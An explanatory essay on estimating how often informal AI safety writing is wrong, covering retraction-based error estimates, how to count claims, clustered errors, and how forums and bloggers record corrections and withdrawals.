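# Building an error rate from revisions in informal AI safety writing

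## Why an error rate is wanted, and what it would measure

Informal AI safety writing consists of arguments, models and findings about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence that authors publish on blogs, forums or project websites, without review by a journal or conference. AI safety studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, including human extinction, and what might prevent it. Much of the field's argument has never appeared in a journal. It appears in long reports on organisations' websites, in forum posts, in newsletters, and on sites built around a single scenario, such as AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which AI systems overtake human researchers within a few years.

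Informal AI safety writing can be published without an editor's approval, and no editor can retract it. An author who discovers a mistake decides alone whether to tell anyone.

### Where the writing appears

Three connected forums host much of the informal writing on AI safety. LessWrong's team describes it as a forum and community for improving human reasoning, with a strong interest in making powerful AI systems safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, founded it in March 2009 with material he had written for an older group blog, according to a history on the EA Forum. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, and it includes posts on AI risk as well as global health and animal welfare. Some of its posts first appeared elsewhere, and in *Additional plans for the new EA Forum* the Centre for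 Effective Altruism offered to copy posts automatically from personal blogs.

The AI Alignment Forum is narrower and more technical. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend.) It opened under that name in October 2018. Its founders wanted an online hub where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join them, according to their statement in the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*. Around 50 to 100 members can post there without review, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, parts of which date from 2021. Under the forum's rules, reviewers accept or reject a non-member's submission within three days and give a rejected author at least one sentence of explanation. Meanwhile, the post goes up on LessWrong, where anyone can comment on it and its author can edit it, and it stays there whatever the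 reviewers decide.

LessWrong posts are not refereed. Moderators screen new users and reject a lot of text written with language models, but nobody has to check a proof or rerun a model before a post appears. Criticism mostly comes afterwards, in the comments. For example, *Embedded Agency* is a well-known sequence of posts about how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. One reader commented under the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* that the sequence had been a confusing introduction to the field. Such a comment may or may not lead the author to change something.

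### A risk estimate and the argument behind it

Anyone who takes a probability from texts like these needs some idea of how often they are wrong. The standard statement of the reason is in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had produced careful arguments that it would not. The paper argues that someone who reads such an argument should not adopt the probability printed in it as their own probability of disaster.

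Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds if the report's argument is sound. The argument might contain a flaw that its authors missed, and in that case the figure is worth very little. Ord and colleagues wrote the point as an identity of probability theory:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the event that the catastrophe occurs, and A is the event that the argument is sound. The terms are then:

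- P(X), the probability of the catastrophe all things considered, which is what the reader wants to know.
- P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. This is the only number the report supplies.
- P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A), the probability that it is not. The two add up to one.
- P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is unsound.

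In their worked example, the report's figure for the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed are each one in a thousand, which multiply to one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Ord and colleagues split soundness into three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. By "adequate" they mean accurate enough for the purpose at hand, so Newtonian mechanics is adequate for most problems but not for the orbits of electrons. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on an inadequate theory, because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. For calculations, they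 thought one error per thousand simple operations was a reasonable guess, and they cited a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription.

Small chances of error add up over a long argument. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), needed around 30 steps to reach its estimate of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far larger than the estimate. The argument did have a gap, because it took the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, when any observers who exist will find that their planet has survived. The experts missed this, and the collider had been running for five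 years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the gap and repaired it. Their repaired estimate was even lower, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

How much does any of this matter when the printed probability is not tiny? Ord and colleagues said plainly that it matters much less, and gave the example of an estimate that moves from 10% to 10.001%. A rearrangement of their formula makes the limit visible:

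P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

The term in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, so allowing for a flawed argument can never move an estimate by more than P(not A). If a safety report estimates a risk at one in a billion, a one in a thousand chance of error is very large by comparison. Informal AI safety writing often argues for risks of several per cent or several tens of per cent, and the same chance of error shifts those estimates by a tenth of a percentage point at most. Doubt about the argument can barely lower an extremely low estimate, but it could move a 50% estimate either up or down. Readers of AI risk arguments therefore need to know roughly how large P(not A) is before they can use the formula.

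### Retractions as a measure of flawed arguments

Ord and colleagues estimated P(not A) from the share of scientific papers that journals retract, or formally withdraw, which gives a rough idea of how often papers have major flaws. They took their numbers from *How many scientific papers should be retracted?* (Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, 2007), which used MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles from more than 5,000 journals. The raw retraction rate was 6.3 papers in 100,000. Cokol and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate what the rate would be if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top tier does, and got between 0.001 and 0.01. Ord and colleagues concluded that P(not A) is probably above 0.001. They treated the retraction rate as a lower bound because a paper can be badly flawed without anyone noticing, or flawed in a way that does not call for retraction.

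The modelled rate is about 16 to 160 times the raw one. The difference comes only from an estimate of how many flaws people would find if they looked harder, not from additional retractions.

There are other reasons to handle the figure with care. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on whether a court could have stopped the LHC, accepts the retraction rate as a possible floor. But it notes that CERN might reply that the physicists' safety paper was simpler than the average MEDLINE article and had received more scrutiny. This reply has force because a rate describes a class of texts, and anyone applying it to a particular text has to argue that the text is typical of the class.

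Retractions also mix mistakes with fraud. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues set fraud aside, citing a study in which 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 came from unintentional error. But Fang and colleagues later reviewed 2,047 retracted biomedical articles and attributed only 21.3% of the retractions to error and 67.4% to misconduct, according to figures quoted in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* Bradford's article *Rising Retraction Rates*, in the magazine *The Scientist*, puts misconduct at 60% of retractions as of April 2026. If only about a fifth of retractions concern honest error, the bottom of the range that Ord and colleagues modelled falls from 0.001 to roughly 0.0002.

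The retraction rate also depends on when and where one counts. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, and an annual rate that passed 0.2% in 2022. The 2022 rate is about thirty times the raw rate available to Ord and colleagues, but science did not become thirty times less reliable in between. In *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, Fanelli (2013) argued that retraction counts follow the efficiency of the system that catches bad papers more closely than they follow the number of bad papers. In his data, retractions had grown by about 20% a year since 1980, while ordinary published corrections had not grown relative to the literature. The growth came mainly from more journals starting to retract papers; the number of retractions per retracting journal had hardly changed.

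In Bradford's article, Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the website Retraction Watch, compares the increase to cancer screening, without which a disease looks rare. Detection probably doesn't fully explain the increase in recent years, because paper mills, businesses that sell authorship on fabricated manuscripts, account for a fifth of the health and life science retractions since 2016. Still, differences between publishers, like Fanelli's trend, suggest that retraction rates partly reflect detection. Jonas Oppenlaender of the University of Oulu found that publishers' retraction rates differ by two orders of magnitude. In remarks reposted by Library Learning Space, he attributed this to editorial culture and detection strategy as well as misconduct.

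### From revisions to errors

Informal AI safety writing has no equivalent of MEDLINE or of Retraction Watch's database, which has more than 64,000 entries, but it does have revisions. A revision is any later change an author makes to what a text claims, announced or not. In a full retraction, the author states publicly that the main claim no longer stands. In a partial retraction, the author withdraws some claims, numbers or steps but keeps the main claim, perhaps in a weaker form. A silent edit changes the text without notice.

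The revision rate of a body of this writing is the number of publicly recorded revisions divided by the total number of claims, arguments or texts in it (the denominator). The error rate is the share of the denominator that is wrong, whether or not anyone has found out, and it is the quantity that bears on P(not A).

Two things must happen before an error shows up as a revision. Somebody has to find it, and the chance of that is the detection probability. Then the finding has to lead to a public change, and the chance of that, for an error somebody has found, is the recording probability. If every revision corrects a real error, and each error counts once, then

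revision rate = error rate × detection probability × recording probability

The revision rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that readers find and the share of those that authors publicly correct. This is arithmetic and needs no theory of how people make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, readers find 40 of those, and authors publicly correct 20 of the 40. The revision rate is then 10% × 40% × 50% = 2%, or 20 in 1,000.

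But many other combinations also give 2%. A revision rate of 2% means an error rate of 4% if people find and publicly correct half of all errors, and 40% if they find and publicly correct one in twenty. The count of revisions alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The difference matters when judging a risk argument, because doubt about the argument can move its estimate by at most 4 percentage points if P(not A) is 4%, but by up to 40 if P(not A) is 40%.

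Since neither probability can exceed one, the error rate is at least as high as the revision rate, provided that revisions correct real errors. Authors also revise because the world has changed, or because a persistent critic has talked them out of something true. If half of the recorded revisions were made for these reasons, a revision rate of 2% would imply only that the error rate is at least 1%.

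Comparisons between sites are also less reliable. A forum where authors often correct themselves may contain fewer uncorrected errors than one where nobody does. Fanelli advised suspicion of journals and fields where retractions are very rare. By the same reasoning, a lack of corrections on a blog does not show that the blog is accurate.

Getting from one rate to the other requires outside information about detection and recording, and there are four difficulties. Nobody has a list of the claims this writing contains, and copies of one post can appear on several sites, so the denominator is uncertain. Readers check some texts harder than others, so the errors they notice are a selective sample. An author may withdraw a number or a step but keep the conclusion, which does not fit a count that sorts arguments into right and wrong. Finally, in *Guide to norms on the Forum*, Lizka asks EA Forum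 authors for kind, relevant and honest writing, but no norm common to these sites requires authors to announce corrections.

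## What to count as one claim

A revision rate or an error rate for informal AI safety writing depends on the unit used as the denominator. An auditor could count texts, arguments, steps of an argument, single claims, or only load-bearing claims, which are those whose failure would change the text's conclusion. The same facts can give a rate of a few per cent or of 100%, depending on which unit the auditor chooses.

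### One post, several rates

A hypothetical post argues that AI systems will soon do most AI research without human help. It makes 120 claims, and its single argument has six steps that must all hold. Twelve of the claims are load-bearing, two for each step. After publication, the author publicly corrects three claims: a date, the size of a company's workforce, and a growth rate. Only the growth rate is load-bearing.

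| Unit | Number in the post | Number with a correction | Revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 120 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Load-bearing claims | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |
| Steps of the argument | 6 | 1 | 16.7% |
| Arguments | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Posts | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The rate per claim suits a reader who wants to quote one figure from the post. It is a poor guide to whether the conclusion holds, because an argument with a faulty step fails even if 117 other claims are sound. The author could also halve the rate, without improving the argument, by adding a history of computing that contains 120 uncontroversial facts.

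The rate per post has the opposite fault. If each of 120 claims in a post had an independent 2.5% chance of being wrong, the post would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Almost every long post would count as wrong, and the rate would mostly measure length. The number of errors per paper, which audits by language models usually report, also depends on length.

Ord and colleagues wanted a probability, P(not A), that applies to a whole argument. Arguments and their steps are therefore the right units in principle, but writers seldom number their steps, and two readers may divide the same argument differently. Some arguments also reach their conclusion by several routes and still hold if one fails. Load-bearing claims, the ones a conclusion depends on, are a workable substitute if somebody can identify them.

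Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had to make a similar judgement in *FactReview*, which describes a system that checks the claims in research papers. In their test set, a core claim is one that directly supports the paper's main contribution or principal findings. They marked the core claims before looking at any system's output. For revisions, it likewise makes sense to mark the core claims before looking at the corrections. Once a correction is public, an author who wants to keep the conclusion has a reason to say the claim never mattered, and a critic has a reason to say everything depended on it.

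### How fact-checkers split a text

Researchers who check the output of language models have worked on this problem for several years. Their usual method is to split a text into small claims and check each one separately. *FActScore* (2023) set the pattern. It defines an atomic fact as a short statement containing one piece of information, and the score of a text is

score = atomic facts that a chosen source supports / all atomic facts in the text

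One minus this score would be an error rate per claim if every unsupported fact were false. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the method: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact has equal weight, and the information in the source does not conflict or overlap. A short biography checked against Wikipedia nearly meets these conditions. An argument about AI risk fails at least two of them, since its readers dispute what the evidence supports and some of its claims matter far more than others.

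Later methods try to be more careful about what enters the count. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, works in four stages:

- It splits the text into sentences and attaches some surrounding context to each.
- A language model decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, and cuts the parts that do not.
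- The model looks for ambiguity. If the context would not lead readers to agree on one meaning, it drops the whole sentence.
- It splits what remains into claims that make sense by themselves, adding implied context in brackets.

Metropolitansky and Larson concluded that splitting a sentence into claims has no clear endpoint, and they left the size of claims out of their criteria for a good extraction. Their example is a sentence saying that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It divides naturally into one claim about each state, but it could also yield the claims that at least one state has a ban and that California exists.

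Treating a large piece of text as one claim also causes problems. In an analysis of a checker's mistakes, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checker often accepted a complex statement on evidence for only part of it. One wrong detail can also make a mostly correct statement count as false. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of a sentence stating France's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the sentence is a single claim, a wrong year makes all of it false. Their method counts the core statement as one unit and each qualifier, such as the year, as another, so a wrong year makes only that unit false. This would suit many revisions of forecasts, because an author who moves a predicted date from 2027 to 2029 has changed a qualifier and kept the core statement.

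Liu and colleagues also found that splitting a sentence can count the same information twice. Their program can split a sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians into four units, although the sentence contains only three pieces of information. This happens because the program attaches the club to each trophy. They therefore count repeated units once. Long reports on AI risk need the same rule, since they tend to give their main estimate in the summary, body and conclusion.

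### How far the counts disagree

Metropolitansky and Larson used the same language model to run four extraction methods on answers from a set of 396 chatbot responses. In the sample they checked for faithfulness to the source, one method produced 7,420 claims and another produced 27,717. Much of the gap came from differences in what the methods counted as worth extracting. The method with the fewest claims covered 56% of the verifiable pieces of information, while the method with the most covered 92% but also included about four-fifths of the unverifiable ones.

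A difference this large need not make an error rate unreliable. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used several methods to split the same machine-written biographies into claims, and got between 20.2 and 43.5 claims per biography on average. Yet the share of claims that the checker found supported stayed between 33.0% and 35.3% for every method but one. The exception, at 24.1%, relied on a grammatical parser and often produced garbled claims. The share was stable because a finer method splits both true and false statements, so the number of supported claims and the total number of claims grow together.

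A revision rate lacks this protection. The invented post has three published corrections, however finely an auditor splits it. If a finer method split the post into 258 claims instead of 120, matching the ratio between Wanner and colleagues' extremes, the revision rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.2%. The auditor can fix this by splitting the corrected passages by the same rule as the rest of the text.

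People disagree as well, though studies differ on how much. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for listing the facts in German administrative documents and revised them several times. Agreement remained highly variable, both between people and between people and language models. The annotators differed most over how finely to divide sentences containing "and" or "if". Only three documents were annotated independently by two people, but the disagreement over conditional sentences is relevant here because arguments about AI risk are full of them.

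Other studies found much better agreement. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators agreed on how many claims a sentence from a scientific paper contained in 93% of the cases they shared. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports 92% agreement on how to divide statements from health videos. In *VISTA* (2025), pairs of annotators listed the claims in the same dialogue, and their lists overlapped by 75% on average (shared claims divided by all claims on either list). Those annotators started from a machine-made list that they could edit, which probably made their lists more similar.

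Agreement seems to be worse when people have to find the claims in a long document. Yue and colleagues asked students with reviewing experience to extract the verifiable claims from research papers, then pooled the students' lists with their own system's list and removed invalid entries. The average participant found 68.3% of the pooled claims. Language models also do poorly on long documents. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tested models on the filings companies make when they first sell shares to the public. Precision, the share of the extracted material that matched claims marked by human annotators, was below 18% for every model. The models did much better at sorting claims into categories when given the claims.

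The definition of a claim affects the error rate most. Yue and colleagues listed every claim in 60 papers and got 7,300, or about 122 per paper, so 120 claims is realistic for the invented post. *RIGOURATE* (2026) counts only sentences presenting an original claim, finding or result that is central to a paper's contributions. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) extracted claims from abstracts alone and got at most five per paper, with an average of 3.68. Three corrections would give an error rate of about 2.5% with 122 claims and about 82% with 3.68. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition of a claim and cover the same parts of the text.

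### Sorting claims by how they can fail

Claims also differ in what would show them to be wrong. Yue and colleagues' system checks a claim of novelty against earlier literature, a theorem against its derivation, a technical detail against the code, and an experimental conclusion against the design of the experiment. For AI safety writing, five types cover most cases:

- Cited facts, such as how many chips a company used to train a model. A reader can compare them with the source.
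- Calculations and code, such as a growth rate fitted to a table of results. A reader can repeat the calculation or run the program.
- Inferences, such as the step from high test scores to good performance at work. A reader can look for a missing assumption or a counterexample.
- Conceptual claims, such as the claim that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off. Readers can argue about them, but usually cannot test them directly.
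- Forecasts, such as a date by which AI systems will do most AI research. Readers have to wait.

A claim that is checkable in principle may still be very hard to check. Of the 28 papers with code in Yue and colleagues' dataset, only 8 produced a run that could serve as evidence for at least one claim, even after automated repairs. The others lacked resources, failed to run, or gave results that did not match the conditions of the claim.

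An inference can be wrong even when every number around it is right, and checking each figure against its source won't catch the error. One paper in the dataset described a system for generating 3D city scenes and credited most of the quality to one component. But by the paper's own measurements, removing that component worsened a standard image-quality score by 4.49 points, while removing a different one worsened it by 15.38.

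Forecasts should be treated separately because a forecast can fail without any error in reasoning. Someone who gives each of ten events an 80% chance should expect about two of them not to happen. Counting those two as errors would penalise the forecaster for being well calibrated. The blogger Scott Alexander leaves failed predictions off his public list of mistakes. A forecast can also come true despite bad reasoning.

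A missed forecast can still be evidence of a mistake. The evidence is much stronger if the author called the event 99% likely than if they called it 60% likely, and a long run of misses in the same direction suggests a faulty model. An auditor can test a large set of forecasts for calibration, but that does not measure the share of claims that are wrong. For a single forecast, it is better to check the data, calculation and inferences behind it, and to count any errors there.

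Conceptual claims are harder still, because people who disagree about whether a capable system would avoid being switched off may also disagree about what counts as a goal and which systems the claim covers. Neither a later withdrawal nor ten years without one would settle whether the claim was wrong. An auditor can record that a conceptual claim contradicts another claim in the same text, but such clear cases are uncommon.

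Fact-checking methods mostly avoid the problem by keeping only verifiable claims. In AI safety writing, that would often remove the claims an argument depends on and keep the dates and chip counts. Automatic extraction can have a similar bias even with empirical material. An early version of the method in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* tended to extract numbers that were easy to copy. In a paper on the atmospheres of hot giant planets, it picked up the finding that most had less water than the Sun's composition would suggest, but missed the interpretation of that finding that the paper's argument depended on.

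It is more honest to put claims that nobody has settled in a third category than to mark every claim right or wrong. Yue and colleagues' annotators left 1,900 of the 7,300 claims unverified, and the participants in their human study left 53.6% of their own claims unverified. Suppose that 15 of the invented post's 120 claims are conceptual and unsettled, and that the three corrected claims are the only errors among the other 105. The error rate is then 2.5% if all 15 conceptual claims are right and 15% if all are wrong. Leaving them out gives 2.9%, but that figure doesn't measure errors in the conceptual part of the argument.

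### When one bug spoils many claims

The invented post's growth rate was wrong. Suppose the author had used it to calculate 29 other figures in the post, making those wrong too. The post would then contain three mistakes and 32 false claims. Dividing by 120 gives 2.5% for mistakes and 26.7% for false claims. The first rate indicates how often the author makes a mistake, and the second how much of the text a reader can rely on. An audit should report both, because a public correction may mention only the original mistake.

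Shared mistakes also affect the margin of error. If an audit of 20 posts with 120 claims each finds that 60 of the 2,400 claims are wrong, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 3.1%. The formula treats the claims as independent, so the interval is too narrow if errors cluster within posts. A few bad posts could account for most of the 60 errors, and another 20 posts might contain far fewer or far more.

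*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same difficulty in tests of language models, where questions often come in related groups. It recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. If the errors within a cluster are unrelated, each item counts as a separate observation. If they always occur together, the whole cluster counts as one. For clusters of equal size, a standard approximation is

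effective number of claims = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of claims checked, m is the number in each post, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same post. If ρ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the 2,400 claims are equivalent to about 186 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.3% to 4.7%. Checking more claims in the same posts hardly helps, because at this correlation no post can count for more than ten independent claims. If the auditor instead checked ten claims in each of 240 posts, the 2,400 claims would be equivalent to about 1,260 independent ones.

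Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the choice of cluster depends on the design of the study, including how the researcher drew the sample. An auditor who picks posts at random should cluster by post, and one who picks authors and reads everything they wrote should cluster by author. Mistakes can also spread between authors. If ten posts take a figure from the same forecast, an error in that figure affects all ten.

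Dependence matters again when an auditor estimates P(not A) from the error rate per claim. Suppose each of the post's 12 load-bearing claims has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 26% if their errors are independent, 2.5% if the claims are always all right or all wrong, and at most 30%, if no two are ever wrong at once. So an auditor who knows the exact error rate per claim, but not how the errors are related, is left with a twelvefold range for the argument. The rate for load-bearing claims may also differ from the average for all claims, so an auditor should measure it separately.

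### Which texts to include

The remaining choice is which texts to draw the claims from. Yue and colleagues' data give some idea of how much this can matter. Among the claims they settled, annotators found a flaw or a serious doubt in 30% from papers accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 46% from papers it rejected. For papers written by AI systems, the share was 56%. These percentages are too high to describe ordinary papers, because the researchers favoured papers with many reviewer complaints and, for most papers, annotated only selected claims. They also don't rank venues reliably, since the share for the journal *Nature Communications* was 45%, almost the same as for the rejected conference papers.

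For informal AI safety writing, the widest choice is to include every post on the relevant forums, which has the advantage of not selecting texts for quality or fame. But this includes questions, event announcements and posts with hardly any readers, many of which contain no argument about risk. If the auditor weights all texts equally, each of these counts as much as AI 2027.

A narrower choice is the posts that a forum's moderators select, such as LessWrong's curated posts. These are likely to be better than average, but they also attract more readers, so they could have more recorded revisions than the rest of the forum even if they contain fewer errors.

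Cited texts are the best sample for someone deciding how far to trust a well-known risk argument. But a text can become widely cited because it was wrong or because its author publicly retracted it, so a list drawn up afterwards could overstate the error rate. An auditor can avoid this by choosing texts by their citation counts on a fixed date and counting only later corrections. This would exclude earlier corrections, which may be a large share, so the rate would cover only errors that were still in the text on that date.

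## Mistakes pages, edit notes and withdrawals: what authors record themselves

A revision rate needs a count of revisions as well as a denominator. For informal AI safety writing, that count depends almost entirely on what authors choose to leave on record. The forums let them change or remove a post without saying so, and only a few writers keep public lists of their mistakes. arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without peer review, is a similar venue with a fuller record.

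### What the forums let authors do

EA Forum authors can rewrite a post at any time. A user who asked about a time limit on edits under *How to use the Forum*, a guide the site has since replaced, was told there is none. The current EA Forum manual describes a version history, but it opens from the page for editing a post, which only the primary author can use, so ordinary readers can't reach it that way.

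Authors can also take a post out of view. The pseudonymous user 98373 complained in *Why I will not be participating in the Draft Amnesty* that they could return a post to draft but not delete it. The head of the forum's team replied that parts of the complaint were misleading, and that users could ask staff to make changes they cannot make themselves. The manual does mention deleting posts. Administrators will also hide a post from search engines if its author asks, which leaves it online but makes it much harder to find.

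LessWrong's FAQ explains voting and moderation at length but has no rule on correcting or retracting a post. One reader asked for it to cover whether authors can delete posts. Moderators can edit other people's posts, usually to repair formatting or glaring typos, and they leave a comment to say so. The FAQ has no similar rule for authors who edit their own posts.

LessWrong also lets authors with enough karma (points from other users' votes) delete comments under their own posts, with or without a public notice. They need 50 points for posts on a personal blog and 2,000 for posts on the front page. An author could therefore fix an error and delete the comment that pointed it out. A user who suggested an addition to the FAQ mentioned a public log of deletions and bans, so an auditor might still discover that a comment had been deleted.

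Some tools leave a clear record of withdrawals. LessWrong has had a button for retracting comments, which strikes through the whole text to show that its author no longer endorses it, but leaves it readable. Authors could not use the button to withdraw a single sentence. A few authors have used titles to mark retractions of posts. The LessWrong user cousin_it added "(retracted)" to the title of a post on logical uncertainty after someone found an error in it, and Sarah Constantin called a follow-up to one of her own posts a partial retraction. An auditor can find such cases with a simple search, but authors don't have to label posts this way.

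Lizka's guide asks EA Forum users to be honest, which presumably rules out edits meant to deceive. It is less clear whether honesty requires a note when someone corrects a wrong number.

### Edits that leave no notice

*Versioning prose*, an essay on how websites handle revisions, describes bloggers' informal habits of adding new information at the bottom of a post or inserting it into the text after "EDIT:" or "ETA:" (edited to add). Some sites have a history section, and a few track every change with the software that programmers use for code. A date of last revision can mislead readers, who may assume that the author updated the whole text that day when only one part changed.

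Silent edits leave corrections out of the revision rate and lower the error rate of the current text. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 were wrong, readers found 40 of those, and authors publicly corrected 20. Suppose the authors silently fixed the other 20 that readers found. The revision rate is still 2%, although authors have corrected 4% of the claims. The error rate of the current text has fallen from 10% to 6%, so an auditor who reads only that version would underestimate how often the authors make mistakes. Someone who quoted the original version may still be repeating one of the 20 silently fixed errors.

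An unannounced edit can also make the discussion under a post misleading. When new editions of two of Yudkowsky's books replaced the older posts on LessWrong, many comments discussed faults that the new text no longer had. The site's developers added a version history to those posts and marked comments that referred to an older version, and they planned to offer the system to all authors. When an author cross-posts between the EA Forum and LessWrong, later edits carry over to the copy but comments do not, so a reader of the copy may see the corrected text without the objection that prompted it.

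Some authors may edit silently because announcing a correction takes effort and the people who read the first version may never come back, not because they want to hide something. One EA Forum user who had updated an old post wrote a second post to tell people about the update, and worried that this was cluttering the site. He suggested that the forum let authors return an updated post to the front page.

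Outsiders can detect silent edits if they have an earlier copy. Both forums let programs download posts, so an auditor could save every new post on AI risk and compare it with the live version a year later. To detect edits already made, the auditor would need a copy saved by the Internet Archive or a reader. Prominent texts are edited silently too. AI 2027, for example, made an unannounced update to its forecast.

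### How journals handle the same problem

At a journal, an editor can retract a paper even if its authors object. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, recently replaced its 2019 retraction guidelines. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE wants journals to publish notices as soon as possible and gives more detail on what each notice should contain. COPE also has separate guidance on expressions of concern, which journals use to warn readers about doubts over a paper. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the update was partly a response to the rise in retractions and to complaints about how long they take. The guidance comes with flowcharts for reaching a decision, and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* describes it as especially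 useful for older articles whose original data may no longer exist.

A retraction also has to reach people who find the paper somewhere else. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the American standards body the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), sets out how publishers should create, pass on and display the data that marks a paper as retracted. NISO warns that researchers may go on using invalid work uncritically if the marking isn't clear and consistent.

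Neither document is binding, since COPE's guidelines are advice and NISO describes every element of its recommendations as discretionary. Journals differ from forums mainly because they have someone other than the author responsible for the record and a common form for corrections. This makes it possible to compile a database of retractions. But journals also retract papers for reasons that have little to do with whether the findings are true. COPE's new grounds for retraction include unverifiable authorship and undisclosed use of AI. A forum that copied the whole system would have a better record of withdrawals, but it would still have to separate out the ones made because of error.

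### Public lists of mistakes

A few bloggers keep a list of their own errors. The most useful for building an error rate is Scott Alexander's *Mistakes*, because he states a rule for what he includes and explains each entry. He lists the times he was "fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post" and someone convinced him of it. He leaves out spelling and grammar errors, failed predictions, and mistakes in the posts where he collects links.

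The list has 57 numbered entries, dated from October 2013 to December 2023. Number 7 is a joke about skipping that number, and he later took back number 47, which leaves 55. These are still not a clean count of fundamental errors, because several concern link posts, which his rule excludes. He also describes one, about whether an antidepressant treats COVID, as not exactly a mistake, because he had given only 60-40 odds that it worked.

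Some entries also cover several errors. In the entry on his criticism of the FDA for delaying a nutritional treatment for infants, he corrects what the treatment does, how many babies died and how long the delay lasted, and adds that he left out facts in the FDA's favour. In another, he accepts that a critic found some new mistakes in his post on ivermectin, but describes only an especially serious one. Dividing 55 by his number of posts would therefore give neither the share of posts with a fundamental error nor the number of errors per post.

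The corrections also affected his conclusions differently. After correcting an error about crime statistics, he reversed his view that crime had not increased since Victorian times. He had also misread a graph about college students, and the correct reading supported his conclusion more strongly. He kept his conclusion about the drug regulator, although some readers he trusts think he should have conceded more. An auditor interested in the claims that conclusions depend on would have to read every entry and decide which conclusions should have changed, including those the author defended.

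Corrections can come years after a post is published. Alexander removed an accusation of journalistic malpractice after about an hour, but a 2014 post arguing that technological progress had not slowed did not appear on his mistakes list until 2019. A count made soon after publication will miss later corrections, so recent posts will tend to look more accurate than old ones.

Some of the corrections are themselves doubtful. In June 2022, Alexander apologised for having misdescribed a politician's views on addiction and mental illness. A year later, after reading the politician's book, he decided that his original description had been right and that he should not have listed it as a mistake. In another entry, he withdrew an inference from a study of sexual arousal because of a follow-up study. A forum commenter argued that he had misread the follow-up, because the responses that supposedly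 undermined his inference were close to those for nonsexual material. If the commenter is right, two of the 56 real entries were false corrections. Nobody seems to have rechecked the rest, so the share could be higher.

Only three entries have anything to do with AI:

- In 2022, Alexander withdrew his claim to have won a bet on progress in AI image generation, after a survey found that most people did not think enough of the images matched their prompts.
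- In 2017, he withdrew a calculation about future computer hardware, from a review of the book *Age of Em*, because it assumed that Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue.
- Also in 2017, he conceded a point about a critic's donations to charity, which he had got wrong in an April Fools' post on AI risk.

None of the three withdraws an argument about AI risk, though Alexander has written about the subject for years and helped write AI 2027. He may never have made an argument that needed withdrawing, or nobody may have convinced him that he did. It is harder to convince someone that a conceptual argument has failed than that they misread a graph, so a list with his inclusion rule will tend to contain mistakes like misread graphs.

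Dan Luu, who writes about computing, keeps a list of at least eight errors that he considers fairly serious, a judgment he admits is subjective. He leaves out typos and details such as a wrong date that changes nothing important. He includes some failed expectations, such as an estimate of how much he could earn from readers' donations, which Alexander's rule would probably exclude. He also sorts his errors by cause, including naivety, insufficient thought and insufficient checking. The error closest to AI risk is in a post on the track record of futurists, where he misread someone's summary of a report. He was unsure of the summary's meaning when he published, and says that reproducing the analysis would have shown him the error immediately.

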